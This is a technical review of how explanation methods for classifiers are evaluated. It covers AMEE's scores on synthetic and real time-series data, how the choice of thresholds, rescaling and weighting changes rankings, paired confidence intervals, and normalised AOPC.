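As an independent check, they measured how well each method identified the salient steps. They rescaled each explanation's scores from 0 to 1, treated every step above .5 as highlighted and calculated the F1 score against the true region. Each cell in the table gives Explanation Power and then F1. The last column gives the Spearman rank correlation between the two across the eight methods, calculated from the rounded values.

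| Dataset | Gradient-SHAP | Integrated gradients | MrSEQL-LIME | ROCKET-LIME | MrSEQL-SHAP | ROCKET-SHAP | MrSEQL-SM | RidgeCV-SM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Middle, CAR | .73 / .81 | .73 / .83 | .39 / .59 | .58 / .70 | .72 / .83 | .76 / .83 | .31 / .50 | .79 / .86 | .91 |
| Small Middle, NARMA | .61 / .75 | .62 / .77 | .33 / .61 | .45 / .66 | .64 / .83 | .71 / .83 | .30 / .43 | .78 / .84 | .99 |
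| Small Middle, Harmonic | .87 / .56 | .86 / .59 | .26 / .51 | .54 / .52 | .41 / .63 | .76 / .80 | .53 / .44 | .91 / .61 | .36 |
| Small Middle, Pseudo-Periodic | .83 / .54 | .84 / .56 | .28 / .45 | .53 / .58 | .40 / .58 | .77 / .74 | .21 / .55 | .85 / .56 | .19 |
| Small Middle, Gaussian Process | .43 / .19 | .53 / .24 | .25 / .42 | .54 / .50 | .23 / .38 | .80 / .65 | .48 / .61 | .50 / .16 | .36 |
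| Rare Time, CAR | .92 / .84 | .93 / .87 | .81 / .59 | .81 / .64 | .85 / .74 | .85 / .72 | .14 / .16 | .95 / .92 | .99 |
| Rare Time, NARMA | .90 / .78 | .92 / .85 | .79 / .60 | .61 / .50 | .85 / .72 | .84 / .74 | .17 / .16 | .93 / .91 | .98 |
| Rare Time, Harmonic | .93 / .42 | .94 / .47 | .32 / .29 | .65 / .39 | .55 / .46 | .84 / .69 | .50 / .29 | 1.00 / .65 | .75 |
| Rare Time, Pseudo-Periodic | .92 / .51 | .96 / .55 | .28 / .25 | .79 / .47 | .54 / .37 | .92 / .63 | .34 / .29 | .97 / .68 | .96 |
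| Rare Time, Gaussian Process | .73 / .21 | .67 / .20 | .09 / .22 | .81 / .37 | .39 / .25 | .98 / .51 | .65 / .34 | .85 / .33 | .52 |

CAR and NARMA are autoregressive processes, on which all five candidate referees reach an accuracy of 1.00.

As expected, the random baseline has a power of 0.00 on all ten datasets, and the oracle has 1.00 on nine. On the tenth, Rare Time Harmonic, the oracle has 0.94, which is lower than RidgeCV-SM's power.

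Nguyen and colleagues report high agreement between power and F1. Agreement is high on the four CAR and NARMA datasets, where the rank correlation is at least .91, but on the other six the correlation ranges from .19 to .96. On Small Middle Harmonic, RidgeCV-SM has a higher power than ROCKET-SHAP (.91 versus .76) but a lower F1 (.61 versus .80). The two scores pick the same best method on seven of the ten datasets. The lowest correlation, .19, is also the most sensitive to small changes in the scores, because six of the eight F1 scores on that dataset lie between .54 and .58.

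Part of the disagreement probably comes from the cut-off of .5. Explanation Power depends only on the order of the scores, but F1 also depends on their size. Suppose an explanation gives five of the 15 salient steps a score of 1, the other ten a score of .3 and all remaining steps a score of 0. Every salient step ranks above the rest, but only five exceed .5, so recall is one third and F1 is .50. This could explain why RidgeCV-SM has an F1 of only .16 on Small Middle Gaussian Process, below the random baseline's .36, but a power of .50.

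SHAP has an advantage under F1 because the software Nguyen and colleagues used gives every step in a segment of the series the same score. If a segment falls within the salient region, all its steps pass the cut-off together.

The synthetic data also favour linear models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* tests a ridge classifier, which ignores the order of the time steps, on three multivariate datasets from the same benchmark. The classifier is perfectly accurate on all three because the classes differ by a constant shift at fixed positions. The paper recommends against using the benchmark to study time-series explanations. RidgeCV-SM has the highest power of the eight methods on eight of the ten synthetic datasets but does little better than random on real data.

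### Adding fill values and referees

The choice of fill value and referee makes little difference on the easy datasets but matters much more on Rare Time Gaussian Process, the hardest dataset. There, the oracle ranks first with all four fill values but sixth with only the local mean or only the local Gaussian fill, behind five methods that use less information about the data.

Small differences may explain the sixth place. Take a referee with an accuracy of .80 and two equally common classes. If the oracle reduces accuracy to .50 at the first 10 percent step and it stays there, the area is .1 × .65 + .9 × .50 = .515. Another explanation can get a smaller area only if accuracy happens to fall below .50. With 100 test series, an accuracy near .50 has a standard error of .05, so the order of several good explanations can be due to chance.

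Nguyen and colleagues take the oracle's rise as evidence for using several fill values. But they added the local fills first and the global fills afterwards, so the rise may only show that the global fills work better on this dataset. Comparing the global fills alone with all four would help settle this.

The experiment that varies the number of referees has a similar problem. On the same dataset, the oracle ranks second with WEASEL alone, first when ROCKET is added, and still first when 1NN-DTW is added too. Each added referee is more accurate than the last, so the improvement could come from the referees' accuracy rather than their number. Even with all three, RidgeCV-SM ranks ahead of ROCKET-LIME, although ROCKET-LIME has the higher F1.

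### How rescaling can reverse a ranking

Areas computed with different referees are hard to compare because some classifiers lose accuracy faster than others. Rescaling puts the areas on a common range, but the comparison of two methods then depends on which other methods are included.

Suppose method X has raw areas of .50 under the first referee and .60 under the second, and method Y has .60 and .55. Lower is better, so X is better by .10 under the first referee and Y is better by .05 under the second. The table shows what happens when a third method is added.

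| | First referee, raw → rescaled | Second referee, raw → rescaled | Average | Explanation Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With Z** | | | | |
| X | .50 → 0 | .60 → .71 | .36 | .73 |
| Y | .60 → .25 | .55 → 0 | .13 | 1.00 |
| Z | .90 → 1 | .62 → 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **With W** | | | | |
| X | .50 → 0 | .60 → .13 | .06 | 1.00 |
| Y | .60 → .91 | .55 → 0 | .45 | .58 |
| W | .61 → 1 | .95 → 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

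Y beats X when Z is included, but the order reverses when W is included. The areas of X and Y are the same in both cases, and the third method always comes last.

This happens because rescaling divides every difference by the range of areas under that referee. Z does very badly under the first referee, so the range there is .40 and X's lead becomes .10/.40 = .25. The range under the second referee is only .07, so Y's smaller lead becomes .05/.07 = .71. With W in place of Z, the ranges are .11 and .40, and X's lead becomes .91 against .13 for Y. Y ranks ahead of X whenever the first referee's range is more than twice the second's. A raw average would rank X ahead of Y in both cases, .55 against .575, but it would give more influence to referees whose areas vary more.

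Nguyen and colleagues also tried standard scaling, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. On the synthetic datasets this ranks the methods in the same order, apart from ties due to rounding. It would not prevent the reversal in the example, because the standard deviation also depends on the third method. Scaling by a range that does not depend on the competing methods, such as the range from the lowest to the highest area a model can attain, would avoid the problem.

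Rescaling also magnifies trivial differences. Areas of .500, .502 and .504 become 0, .5 and 1, just as areas of .30, .50 and .70 do. A referee that barely distinguishes the methods therefore has as much influence on the average as one that separates them clearly.

The effect is visible when Nguyen and colleagues apply the 2020 version to the synthetic data and rescale its results. With the default noise, all methods, including the oracle, have a power of 0.00 on four datasets, because the noise was too weak to change the referees' accuracy. On Rare Time CAR, the random baseline and RidgeCV-SM have a power of 1.00, and all other methods, including the oracle, have 0.00. Since only two values occur, the methods probably fell into two groups with almost identical areas. When the steps are 10 percent wide, one extra error among 100 test series at one interior threshold changes an area by 0.001,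 and rescaling could turn that into the difference between 0 and 1.

With much stronger noise, the oracle ranked first on seven datasets, compared with two under the default noise and nine under AMEE. It still ranked sixth on Rare Time Gaussian Process.

### Results on real data

Nguyen and colleagues also applied AMEE to 15 real datasets, including electrocardiograms, human movements, sensor readings and spectra of food samples. No oracle was available. The last column of the table gives the number of datasets on which a method had lower power than the random baseline.

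| Method | Average power | Ranked first | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-SHAP | .84 | 7 | 1 |
| MrSEQL-SHAP | .73 | 4 | 3 |
| GradientSHAP | .56 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | .56 | 2 | 5 |
| MrSEQL-LIME | .55 | 0 | 7 |
| ROCKET-LIME | .41 | 0 | 5 |
| RidgeCV-SM | .39 | 0 | 7 |
| Random | .37 | 0 | – |
| MrSEQL-SM | .31 | 0 | 9 |

SHAP does best, whether it explains ROCKET or MrSEQL. But the random baseline does much better here than on the synthetic data. It ranks last on only three datasets and beats a real method in 43 of 120 comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some methods highlight the wrong parts of a series, and they recommend discarding any method that does worse than random.

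A method may also fall below random on real data partly because it highlights connected stretches, while random scores scatter the replaced steps over the whole series. Isolated jumps can disrupt a classifier more than one smooth patch, even where the original values carried little information. In the synthetic data, losing a few scattered steps does little harm because every step of the salient region has the same shift.

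Because the real data have no oracle, the best method on them automatically gets a power of 1.00, even if all the explanations are poor. On the synthetic data, a method usually has to match the oracle to reach 1.00.

For three of the datasets, Nguyen and colleagues compared the highlighted regions with expert knowledge. One dataset contains spectra of Arabica and Robusta coffee, which differ mainly in chlorogenic acid (roughly steps 150 to 240) and to a lesser extent in caffeine (steps 40 to 75). ROCKET-SHAP, which AMEE ranks first, highlights the last peak in the chlorogenic acid region. GradientSHAP, which has the lowest power apart from random, highlights small, disconnected regions.

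The second dataset, GunPoint, records the hand movements of actors who either draw a gun or point a finger. The classes differ just before the hand reaches shoulder height, because only the actors with a gun reach down to a holster. AMEE ranks integrated gradients first and ROCKET-LIME, which misses this part of the movement, last. However, random scores have a power of .81, close to ROCKET-SHAP's .84, so this dataset supports AMEE less strongly than the pictures of the best and worst explanations suggest.

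The third dataset contains jumps in three classes: normal, with bent knees, and with a stumble on landing. According to the experts, the middle of the series separates the first two classes, and the end identifies a stumble. The three MrSEQL explanations highlight these parts and have the highest power, from 0.90 to 1.00. Integrated gradients highlights other parts and has a power of 0.00.

All five candidate classifiers qualify as referees for the jump data, with accuracies from .92 to .97. But with ResNet (.92) as the only referee, the random explanation ranks best by a wide margin. With all five referees, its score falls to .24, which is still higher than the scores of GradientSHAP and integrated gradients.

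This is the clearest case for using several referees. High accuracy on intact series does not show how a classifier will respond to altered ones, and ResNet may be more sensitive to scattered replacements. Averaging reduces the influence of one unusual referee, but it would not help if most referees shared that sensitivity.

### What the referees measure

AMEE measures how informative the highlighted steps are to the referees, which are not the model being explained, so an explanation that is faithful to the model can score badly. If a classifier distinguishes the two coffees only by caffeine, a faithful explanation highlights steps 40 to 75, but the referees may still classify the coffees correctly by chlorogenic acid after those steps are perturbed.

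Conversely, a researcher could score each time step by the difference between the two classes' average values, without looking at any classifier. On the synthetic data, this would find the salient region and probably achieve a high Explanation Power. The oracle doesn't depend on a classifier either, since it describes how the data were made.

A faithful explanation of a bad classifier should also score badly under AMEE. MrSEQL has an accuracy of .51 on Rare Time Gaussian Process, about the same as guessing. An explanation that correctly describes such a model will probably highlight irrelevant steps, so MrSEQL-LIME's score of .09 is weak evidence about whether LIME is faithful. Nguyen and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP scored better with ROCKET than with MrSEQL on the synthetic datasets where ROCKET was more accurate, and treated this as a sanity check. This dependence on the classifier's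 accuracy is reassuring if AMEE is meant to measure informativeness, but would be a flaw if it were meant to measure faithfulness.

The comparison of ROCKET with MrSEQL is not entirely neutral, because both are also candidate referees. By the published accuracies, ROCKET qualifies as a referee on all 25 datasets, but MrSEQL doesn't qualify on the six synthetic datasets where it is less accurate. On those six, explanations of ROCKET are therefore evaluated partly with ROCKET itself. This advantage is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the ROCKET versions also have higher F1 scores on all six, and F1 involves no referees. It also can't explain SHAP's lead over LIME on real data, because that lead appears with both classifiers.

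If the classifier being explained were the only referee, AMEE would measure faithfulness instead, but explanations of different classifiers would no longer be directly comparable. Neither version shows whether an explanation works equally well for every class, which Baer and colleagues examine.

### Series with several channels

Many time series have several channels, such as acceleration along three axes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* adapts AMEE to such data by joining the channels end to end into one series. A recording of a jump with three channels of 596 steps becomes a series of 1,788 steps. The study compares SHAP with dCAM, a method designed for neural networks that process several channels.

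| Method | Power, jumps | Power, military press |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on joined channels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | .99 | .07 |
| dCAM | .39 | .33 |
| SHAP on separate channels | .05 | not tested |
| Ridge classifier weights | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The military press is a weightlifting exercise, recorded here as the heights of eight body points. SHAP on joined channels is clearly best, and expert opinion independently supports this result. Both the experts and SHAP rank the elbows and wrists as most important and the hips as least important, whereas dCAM ranks the hips first.

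The paper suggests that quiet stretches after the jump could explain why the same method barely beats random scores on the jumps. The referees may be another reason, since MrSEQL has an accuracy of only .76 on the joined series, compared with .88 for ROCKET and .92 for WEASEL. MrSEQL would fail AMEE's usual rule if the average were taken over these three classifiers.

Joining the channels also affects the fill values. The local mean and variance still come from one channel at one time step, but the global ones combine all the channels. If one channel varies around 10 and another around 0, a global mean of 5 is unusual in both. Unless the channels have similar scales, the global fills may test how a referee handles unusual values more than whether the explanation identified the right steps.

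The computation can also take many hours. For the military press data, AMEE took 4.8 hours to run. SHAP took 24 hours to produce its explanations, while dCAM took 15 minutes.

*Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) uses InterpretTime, another evaluation method based on perturbation. According to Baer and colleagues, the paper extends the method by averaging over several perturbation strategies, as AMEE does, and by replacing chunks of a series. Replacing chunks in the random baseline as well would help to show how much of the baseline's strength on real data comes from scattered replacements.

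## How the choice of thresholds changes the ranking

AMEE averages over referees and fill values but not over sets of thresholds, and the choice of thresholds alone can determine a ranking, as the example curves A and B from the opening section show. The table lists the average height of each curve up to different cutoffs, calculated by dividing the area up to each cutoff by the range covered.

| Last threshold | A | B | Better explanation |
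|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | .75 | .85 | A |
| 40% | .66 | .74 | A |
| 60% | .62 | .62 | tie |
| 80% | .58 | .54 | B |
| 100% | .54 | .49 | B |

Up to the crossing at 33 percent, the area between the two curves is .033 in A's favour. At a threshold of 60 percent, A and B tie. Above 60 percent, B leads, and its lead grows until the curves meet again at 100 percent.

Leaving out thresholds in the middle can also reverse the order. With only 0, 20 and 100 percent, the areas are .51 for A and .61 for B, although both curves still cover the full range. The trapezoidal rule gives the 20 percent threshold a weight of .5 instead of .2, so A's lead of .20 at that point becomes a lead of .10 in the area. In place of the thresholds at which B does better, the rule draws a straight line from .80 at 20 percent to .30 at 100 percent, although accuracy under B reaches .30 at 60 percent.

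### Grids in published work

Atanasova and colleagues masked from 0 to 100 percent of the words in steps of 10 percent. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, used the same thresholds to measure the accuracy of image classifiers. Liu and colleagues added a threshold at 5 percent and stopped at 90. For time series, *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) removes blocks of 5 percent and stops at 50, which limits the evaluation to ten runs of the model per series.

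The shortest range here comes from Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, who stopped at 20 percent. They asked the language model Llama 3.1-8B questions about short passages and blocked its attention to the highest-scoring tokens of each passage. A generated answer has no simple accuracy, so the height of their curve is the quality of the output relative to the unmasked run:

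c(t) = v(t) / v(0)

Here v(t) is a quality measure with a share t of the tokens masked. One such measure is ROUGE-L, the overlap in wording between the new answer and the original one. The truncated area is:

Area = (1/T) × Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) × (c(tᵢ₋₁) + c(tᵢ)) / 2, with T = .20

Dividing the area by T doesn't affect the ranking. It puts the area on a scale where 1 means that masking changed nothing, whatever the length of the range.

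The next table shows the areas for A and B on each of the four grids. Values between the known points are linearly interpolated, and each area is divided by the range it covers.

| Thresholds (%) | Used by | Share of range in first 20% of input | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, …, 100 | Atanasova and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | 20% | .54 | .49 |
| 0, 5, 10, 20, …, 90 | Liu and colleagues | 22% | .56 | .51 |
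| 0, 5, 10, …, 50 | *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* | 40% | .64 | .67 |
| 0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 | Lan and colleagues | 100% | .75 | .85 |

An explanation scores well on the first two grids if it ranks most of the relevant parts above the rest, even if the parts it ranks first are only moderately relevant. On the last grid, it scores well if the parts it ranks first are highly relevant, and the order of the remaining 80 percent has no effect. The extra threshold at 5 percent in the second grid makes the start of the curve more exact but hardly changes which explanations score well. It would matter more in a plain average of the 11 accuracies, because three of them come from the first 10 percent of the input.

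Image researchers also differ in how many pixels they remove. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most remove all of them, but some stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 percent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids choosing a grid of thresholds by testing every number of removed parts and counting how often the predicted label changes. Testing every number is computationally practical for sentences but not for photographs.

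### Early thresholds or the full range

The practical argument for early thresholds is that people read only the top-ranked features in an explanation. If a program highlights three words of a 20-word tweet, how it ranked the other 17 makes no difference to the reader.

Early thresholds also alter the input less. A photograph with 80 percent of its pixels greyed out is unlike the classifier's training data, so the classifier's errors may have little to do with the explanation. Wu and colleagues show this for a photograph of a linnet. By the time they had removed the top 30 percent of the pixels, the network's confidence had dropped by more than .9, and it stayed down as they removed more. The same happened with two explanation methods and with random scores, so the three were hardly distinguishable over the last 70 percent of the range.

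However, a steep early drop doesn't always mean that a method has found what the classifier normally uses. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods on two image networks and found that integrated gradients reduced the output fastest at first but then stagnated, much like curve A. The review connects this with adversarial examples, in which a small change to the input misleads a network although the object is still visible. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. An early cut-off would have favoured integrated gradients for finding pixels where small changes mislead the network.

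Early thresholds also suit compact evidence better than evidence spread across the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) distinguishes explanations that capture a compact set of sufficient evidence from those that capture the evidence broadly. If a long film review states its verdict ten times, only later thresholds can separate a method that finds all ten statements from one that finds three.

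The main argument for using the full range is that nobody has to choose a cut-off. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, accept that stopping early would limit the damage to inputs, but point out that it adds another setting a researcher could adjust to favour a method. Using the full range is still a choice about weight, though, because half of it consists of inputs that have lost more than half their content.

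A perturbation run can stop early for a stated reason. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, remove time steps in both orders and stop each run at 50 percent, so that the two runs together replace every part of the series once. A run can also stop for each example when its predicted label changes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) supplements its deletion and insertion scores with the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The average of this measure can differ from the full-range area because it excludes everything after the first label change.

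### Weighted areas

A weighted area keeps the later thresholds but counts them less. The Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) of Šimić and colleagues adds up the gaps between the two removal orders:

DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³, for i = 1 to n

Lᵢ is the predicted probability at point i when the least relevant parts are perturbed first, and Mᵢ is the probability when the most relevant parts are perturbed first. The two are equal at the first point, which is the intact input. Dividing the sum by its largest attainable value gives a score between −1 and 1, and a negative score means the explanation's relevance order is backwards.

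The cubic weights fall quickly. With five steps of 10 percent, the first step has 56 percent of the total weight, the second has 28 percent, and the last has less than half a percent. With twenty steps of 2.5 percent, the first 10 percent of the series still has 58 percent of the weight, so the emphasis on the start of the series barely depends on the step size.

In the example, cubic weights on the five thresholds after the intact input give averages of .57 for A and .62 for B, so A ranks first even though the whole curve counts. Quadratic weights also favour A, by .02, but linear weights (5:4:3:2:1) favour B by .02. The choice of exponent can therefore change the ranking, just as the choice of cut-off can, and a researcher who uses a weighted area needs to justify the exponent in the same way.

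### Studies that varied the steps or the cut-off

In the largest test of step size, Šimić and colleagues compared regions of 2.5 and 10 percent on five datasets with five types of neural network, 12 explanation methods and 23 fill values. The average ranking of the methods hardly changed. Occlusion (which they call feature ablation) and integrated gradients shifted by a statistically significant amount but stayed first and second among the methods that work with every network.

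The exception was GradCAM, which works only on convolutional networks and produces blurry, broad highlights. On those networks, it ranked first with the larger regions and behind occlusion with the smaller ones. This makes sense because a larger region matches a broad highlight better than a smaller one does.

These results are reassuring about step size but provide little evidence about cut-offs, since every run stopped at 50 percent. They are also averages over many datasets and fill values, weighted towards the fill values that best separated relevant from irrelevant parts. Rankings from a study with one dataset and one fill value may be more sensitive to step size.

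Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, varied the cut-off, but only near the start of the curve. They removed single pixels from 10,000 small photographs and calculated AOPC after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 pixels, or about 2 to 10 percent of each image. For each cut-off, they measured how well the explanation methods' rankings agreed across images, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

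With the dataset mean as the fill, alpha rose from .29 at 20 pixels to .48 at 100. With random colours, it rose only from .15 to .22. All four values are below .65, a common minimum for reliable agreement. The methods compared include an edge detector that ignores the network and was consistently ranked low. Without it, the values for the mean fill drop to .19 and .37. A longer range therefore made the ranking for a single image more reliable, but not reliable enough to choose a method for another image.

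Wickstrøm and colleagues show that a researcher can sometimes deliberately change which method ranks first by adjusting several settings at once. They combined three step sizes and three fill values, with and without normalising the saliency scores, which gives 18 versions of the area, all common in the literature. On a set of chest X-rays, each of the three methods they tested came first under some version. On ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient came first both under the usual settings and under those chosen to favour its rivals.

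The effect of step size is unclear because the published comparisons change it together with the other settings. Some reversals also involve small differences in score. On the X-rays, the plain gradient beats a version of SHAP under one combination of settings (19.61 to 19.99, where lower is better) and loses under another (19.95 to 19.55). With 500 images and no confidence interval for the difference, chance could explain either result.

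The largest reported changes in area are probably due in part to how the area is calculated. LRP's area on handwritten digits falls from 25.20 under the usual settings to 7.86 under the most favourable ones. An area under a probability curve can't exceed 1 if the thresholds run from 0 to 1, so the calculation apparently gives each step a width of 1. If so, halving the number of steps roughly halves the area for any explanation. This doesn't affect comparisons of methods under the same settings, but areas calculated with different sets of thresholds can't be compared.

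To address this, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks. The plain gradient had the best area on three of the four datasets under the usual settings, but it comes last on average rank, with a score of .41 against .29 for LRP and .31 for SHAP (lower is better). The ranks varied widely between settings, with standard deviations of up to .31, so this order is uncertain. Like AMEE's rescaling, average ranks depend on which other methods are compared.

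The number of steps had a clearer effect on another measure. Wu and colleagues propose a score that measures whether groups of pixels with higher saliency have larger effects when each group is replaced separately. When they divided the images into 5, 10 and 20 groups, one method ranked sixth, third and second, respectively. The area under the curve should be less sensitive to the number of steps, because a finer grid only adds points to the same curve, whereas their score compares different groups each time.

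### Errors from wide steps

Wide steps between thresholds can still hide large differences. Suppose accuracy drops from .90 to .30 and stays there, after 2 percent of the input is removed under one explanation and after 18 percent under another. The true areas are .31 and .41. With thresholds every 20 percent, both explanations have accuracies of .90, .30, .30 and so on, so both get an area of .36. Steps of 10 percent give .33 and .39, which puts the two explanations in the right order.

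If accuracy never rises as more of the input is removed, the true area within each step lies between the step width times the lower accuracy and the step width times the higher one. The trapezoidal rule takes the midpoint, so its total error is at most half the step width times the overall drop in accuracy.

For A and B the limit is .1 × .60 = .06 each, which is more than the gap of .05 between them. A finer grid could therefore reverse the full-range ranking, even though the current grid covers everything from 0 to 100 percent. Steps of 5 percent would reduce the limit to .015 each, which is small enough to settle the ranking. Real curves sometimes rise, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold.

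*Learn to Rank* (2026) trained a network to produce explanations with good deletion and insertion scores, and found only marginal gains from using more than 16 steps. Short texts may not allow a fine grid of thresholds. The passages that Lan and colleagues used average 169 tokens, so their 1 percent threshold masks one or two tokens in a passage of average length and corresponds to less than one token in a passage of 60.

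### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample, so every point on the curve is uncertain. With N examples and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For 100 examples, the standard error of .05 mentioned earlier is as large as the gap between A and B.

Averaging accuracies across thresholds only partly cancels their sampling errors, because the errors at successive thresholds are correlated. If the test set contains unusually many examples that are easy to classify from a few parts, accuracy will be too high at 20, 40 and 60 percent. For curve A with 100 examples, treating the six accuracies as independent gives a standard error of .021 for the area. If misclassified examples stay misclassified at all later thresholds, the correct standard error is .042.

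The areas of individual examples, described in the opening section, give a standard error for the overall area that accounts for the correlation between thresholds. It is their standard deviation divided by √N.

To compare two methods, a researcher should subtract their areas example by example. Of the 100 examples, the same 10 are wrong from the start under both A and B, and the same 30 are still right when everything has been replaced. If wrong examples stay wrong, the difference for each of these 40 is zero. Even if the other 60 respond to A and B independently, the standard error of the difference is .029, compared with .055 if the two areas came from separate test sets. The 95% interval for B's lead of .05 is then about −.01 to .11. With 400 examples, the interval would be about .02 to .08.

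A paired bootstrap gives similar intervals without a formula:

1. Draw N examples at random from the test set, with replacement.
2. Calculate both methods' areas on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

The bootstrap also works for macro F1. Šimić and colleagues instead use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, another paired method, and correct for the number of comparisons. That test uses the ranks of the differences rather than their average, so it can favour a method that is slightly better on most examples but much worse on a few, even if its average area is worse.

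Separate intervals for each method are less useful. Lan and colleagues report truncated ROUGE-L areas of .619 for their own method and .609 for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, each with a 95% interval of ±.021 from 350 questions. The overlap does not show whether the gap of .010 is real, because both methods were tested on the same questions. Their figures for the two removal orders suggest how much pairing can narrow an interval. For their own method, the interval for the difference between the orders is ±.021, but it would be ±.025 if the two areas were independent.

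A method can be unreliable on individual inputs even when the interval around its average score is narrow. Tomsett and colleagues had such a large test set that the intervals around their average scores were barely visible, yet scores varied greatly from image to image. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore recommends plotting the distribution of score drops over all samples of a time-series dataset.

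### What to report

A comparison of explanation methods should include:

1. The whole curve for each method and for random scores, even if the area stops early.
2. The exact thresholds, any weights, the rule for rounding to whole tokens or pixels, and whether the area is divided by its range. Choosing these before seeing the results prevents a search for a favourable grid.
3. The number of test examples and a paired 95% interval for the difference between methods.
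4. The ranking under at least two cut-offs, such as 20 and 100 percent.

With 100 examples and the same assumptions as before, up to 20 percent A would be better than B by .10, with an interval of .05 to .15. Over the full range, B would be better by .05, with an interval of −.01 to .11. Someone who plans to show users only the top fifth of each input has good reason to choose A, but the evidence for B over the full range is inconclusive.

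## Comparing areas between models: the normalised AOPC study

Researchers sometimes compare areas between classifiers, for instance to argue that a new training method makes a network easier to explain. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models, and showed that such comparisons can lead to false conclusions. The lowest and highest scores an explanation can reach depend on the model and the input, so a perfect explanation of one model can score worse than a flawed explanation of another.

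### Why the attainable scores differ

Suppose two hypothetical classifiers score the review "an awful, dull, pointless film". The single-word model gives the label "negative" a probability of 1 if the review contains "awful" and 0 otherwise. The redundant model gives that label a probability of 1 if the review contains any of "awful", "dull" or "pointless".

Edin and colleagues calculate AOPC by removing one word at a time. Unlike Samek and colleagues, they do not count the intact input as a step, so the AOPC for this review is the average of five drops.

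For the single-word model, the best ranking puts "awful" first, so the probability falls by 1 at the first removal and the AOPC is 1.00. The worst ranking puts "awful" last, which gives .20. For the redundant model, no ranking can lower the probability before the third removal, so the highest AOPC is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = .60. The lowest is again .20.

An explanation of the single-word model that wrongly ranks "awful" second scores .80, higher than a perfect explanation of the redundant model.

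Edin and colleagues make the same point with four toy models. Each has four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 1.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| .2x₁ + .3x₂ + .1x₃ + .4x₄ | .50 | .75 |
| .1x₂ + .7x₃ + .2x₄ | .35 | .90 |
| .7(x₁ or x₂) + .3(x₃ or x₄) | .325 | .60 |
| .7(x₁ and x₂) + .3(x₃ and x₄) | .65 | .925 |

The first two models are linear, so their weights are the correct explanation. That explanation gets an AOPC of .75 for the first model and .90 for the second, and the scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on one feature. An AOPC of .65 is better than any explanation can achieve for the "or" model, but it is the worst possible result for the "and" model.

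Edin and colleagues call the AOPC "comprehensiveness" when the most relevant words are perturbed first and "sufficiency" when the least relevant are perturbed first. Both are averages over every step. Lower sufficiency is better, and its best possible value is the lowest attainable AOPC.

In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026), deleting features in random order gives an AOPC of .666 for a model of log prices, which is higher than the .412 that the best explanation method gets for a model of retail orders. The two models' outputs are on different scales, which is one more reason why raw AOPC scores are little help in judging which model has the better explanations.

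### The normalisation

Normalised AOPC (NAOPC) places each score between the two limits for the same model and input:

1. Calculate the AOPC for the explanation's ranking.
2. Find the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could get.
3. Calculate NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
4. Average the results over the test set.

The formula in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. The paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest value instead, and the published scores are consistent with the algorithm.

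In the review example, the perfect explanation of the redundant model now scores (.60 − .20)/(.60 − .20) = 1.00. The flawed explanation of the single-word model scores (.80 − .20)/(1.00 − .20) = .75. Unlike the rescaled scores in AMEE, these scores do not depend on which other methods are compared.

For a single input, normalising cannot change the order of the explanations. Shanklin and colleagues use this fact in their formal framework, where every pair of explanations keeps its order if the multiplier is positive and both the multiplier and the shift depend only on the model and input. But averages over several inputs can change order. Suppose one model depends on a single word in the first review and on any of three words in the second, with the limits given above. Method X scores .40 on the first review and .60 on the second, while method Y scores 1.00 and .20. Y has the higher raw average,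 .60 against .50. After normalisation, X scores .25 and 1.00, Y scores 1.00 and 0, and X has the higher average, .63 against .50.

### Finding the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries every possible ranking of the words. Twelve words have 12!, or about 479 million, rankings, so Edin and colleagues used it only on texts of up to 12 words. A faster exact method should be possible, because the model's output depends on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve words have only 4,096 subsets, and after running the model on each one, standard dynamic programming can find the best and worst orders.

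For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search. To find the upper limit, the search does the following:

1. Start with no words removed.
2. Extend each ranking under consideration by every word that it does not yet contain, and run the model on each result.
3. Keep the B rankings with the largest total drop so far.
4. Repeat until the rankings contain all the words.

A second search keeps the smallest totals and finds the lower limit. The idea comes from Zhou and Shah (2022), who use beam search to produce explanations in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They argue that if a metric defines a good explanation, a researcher can search directly for the ranking that scores best on it.

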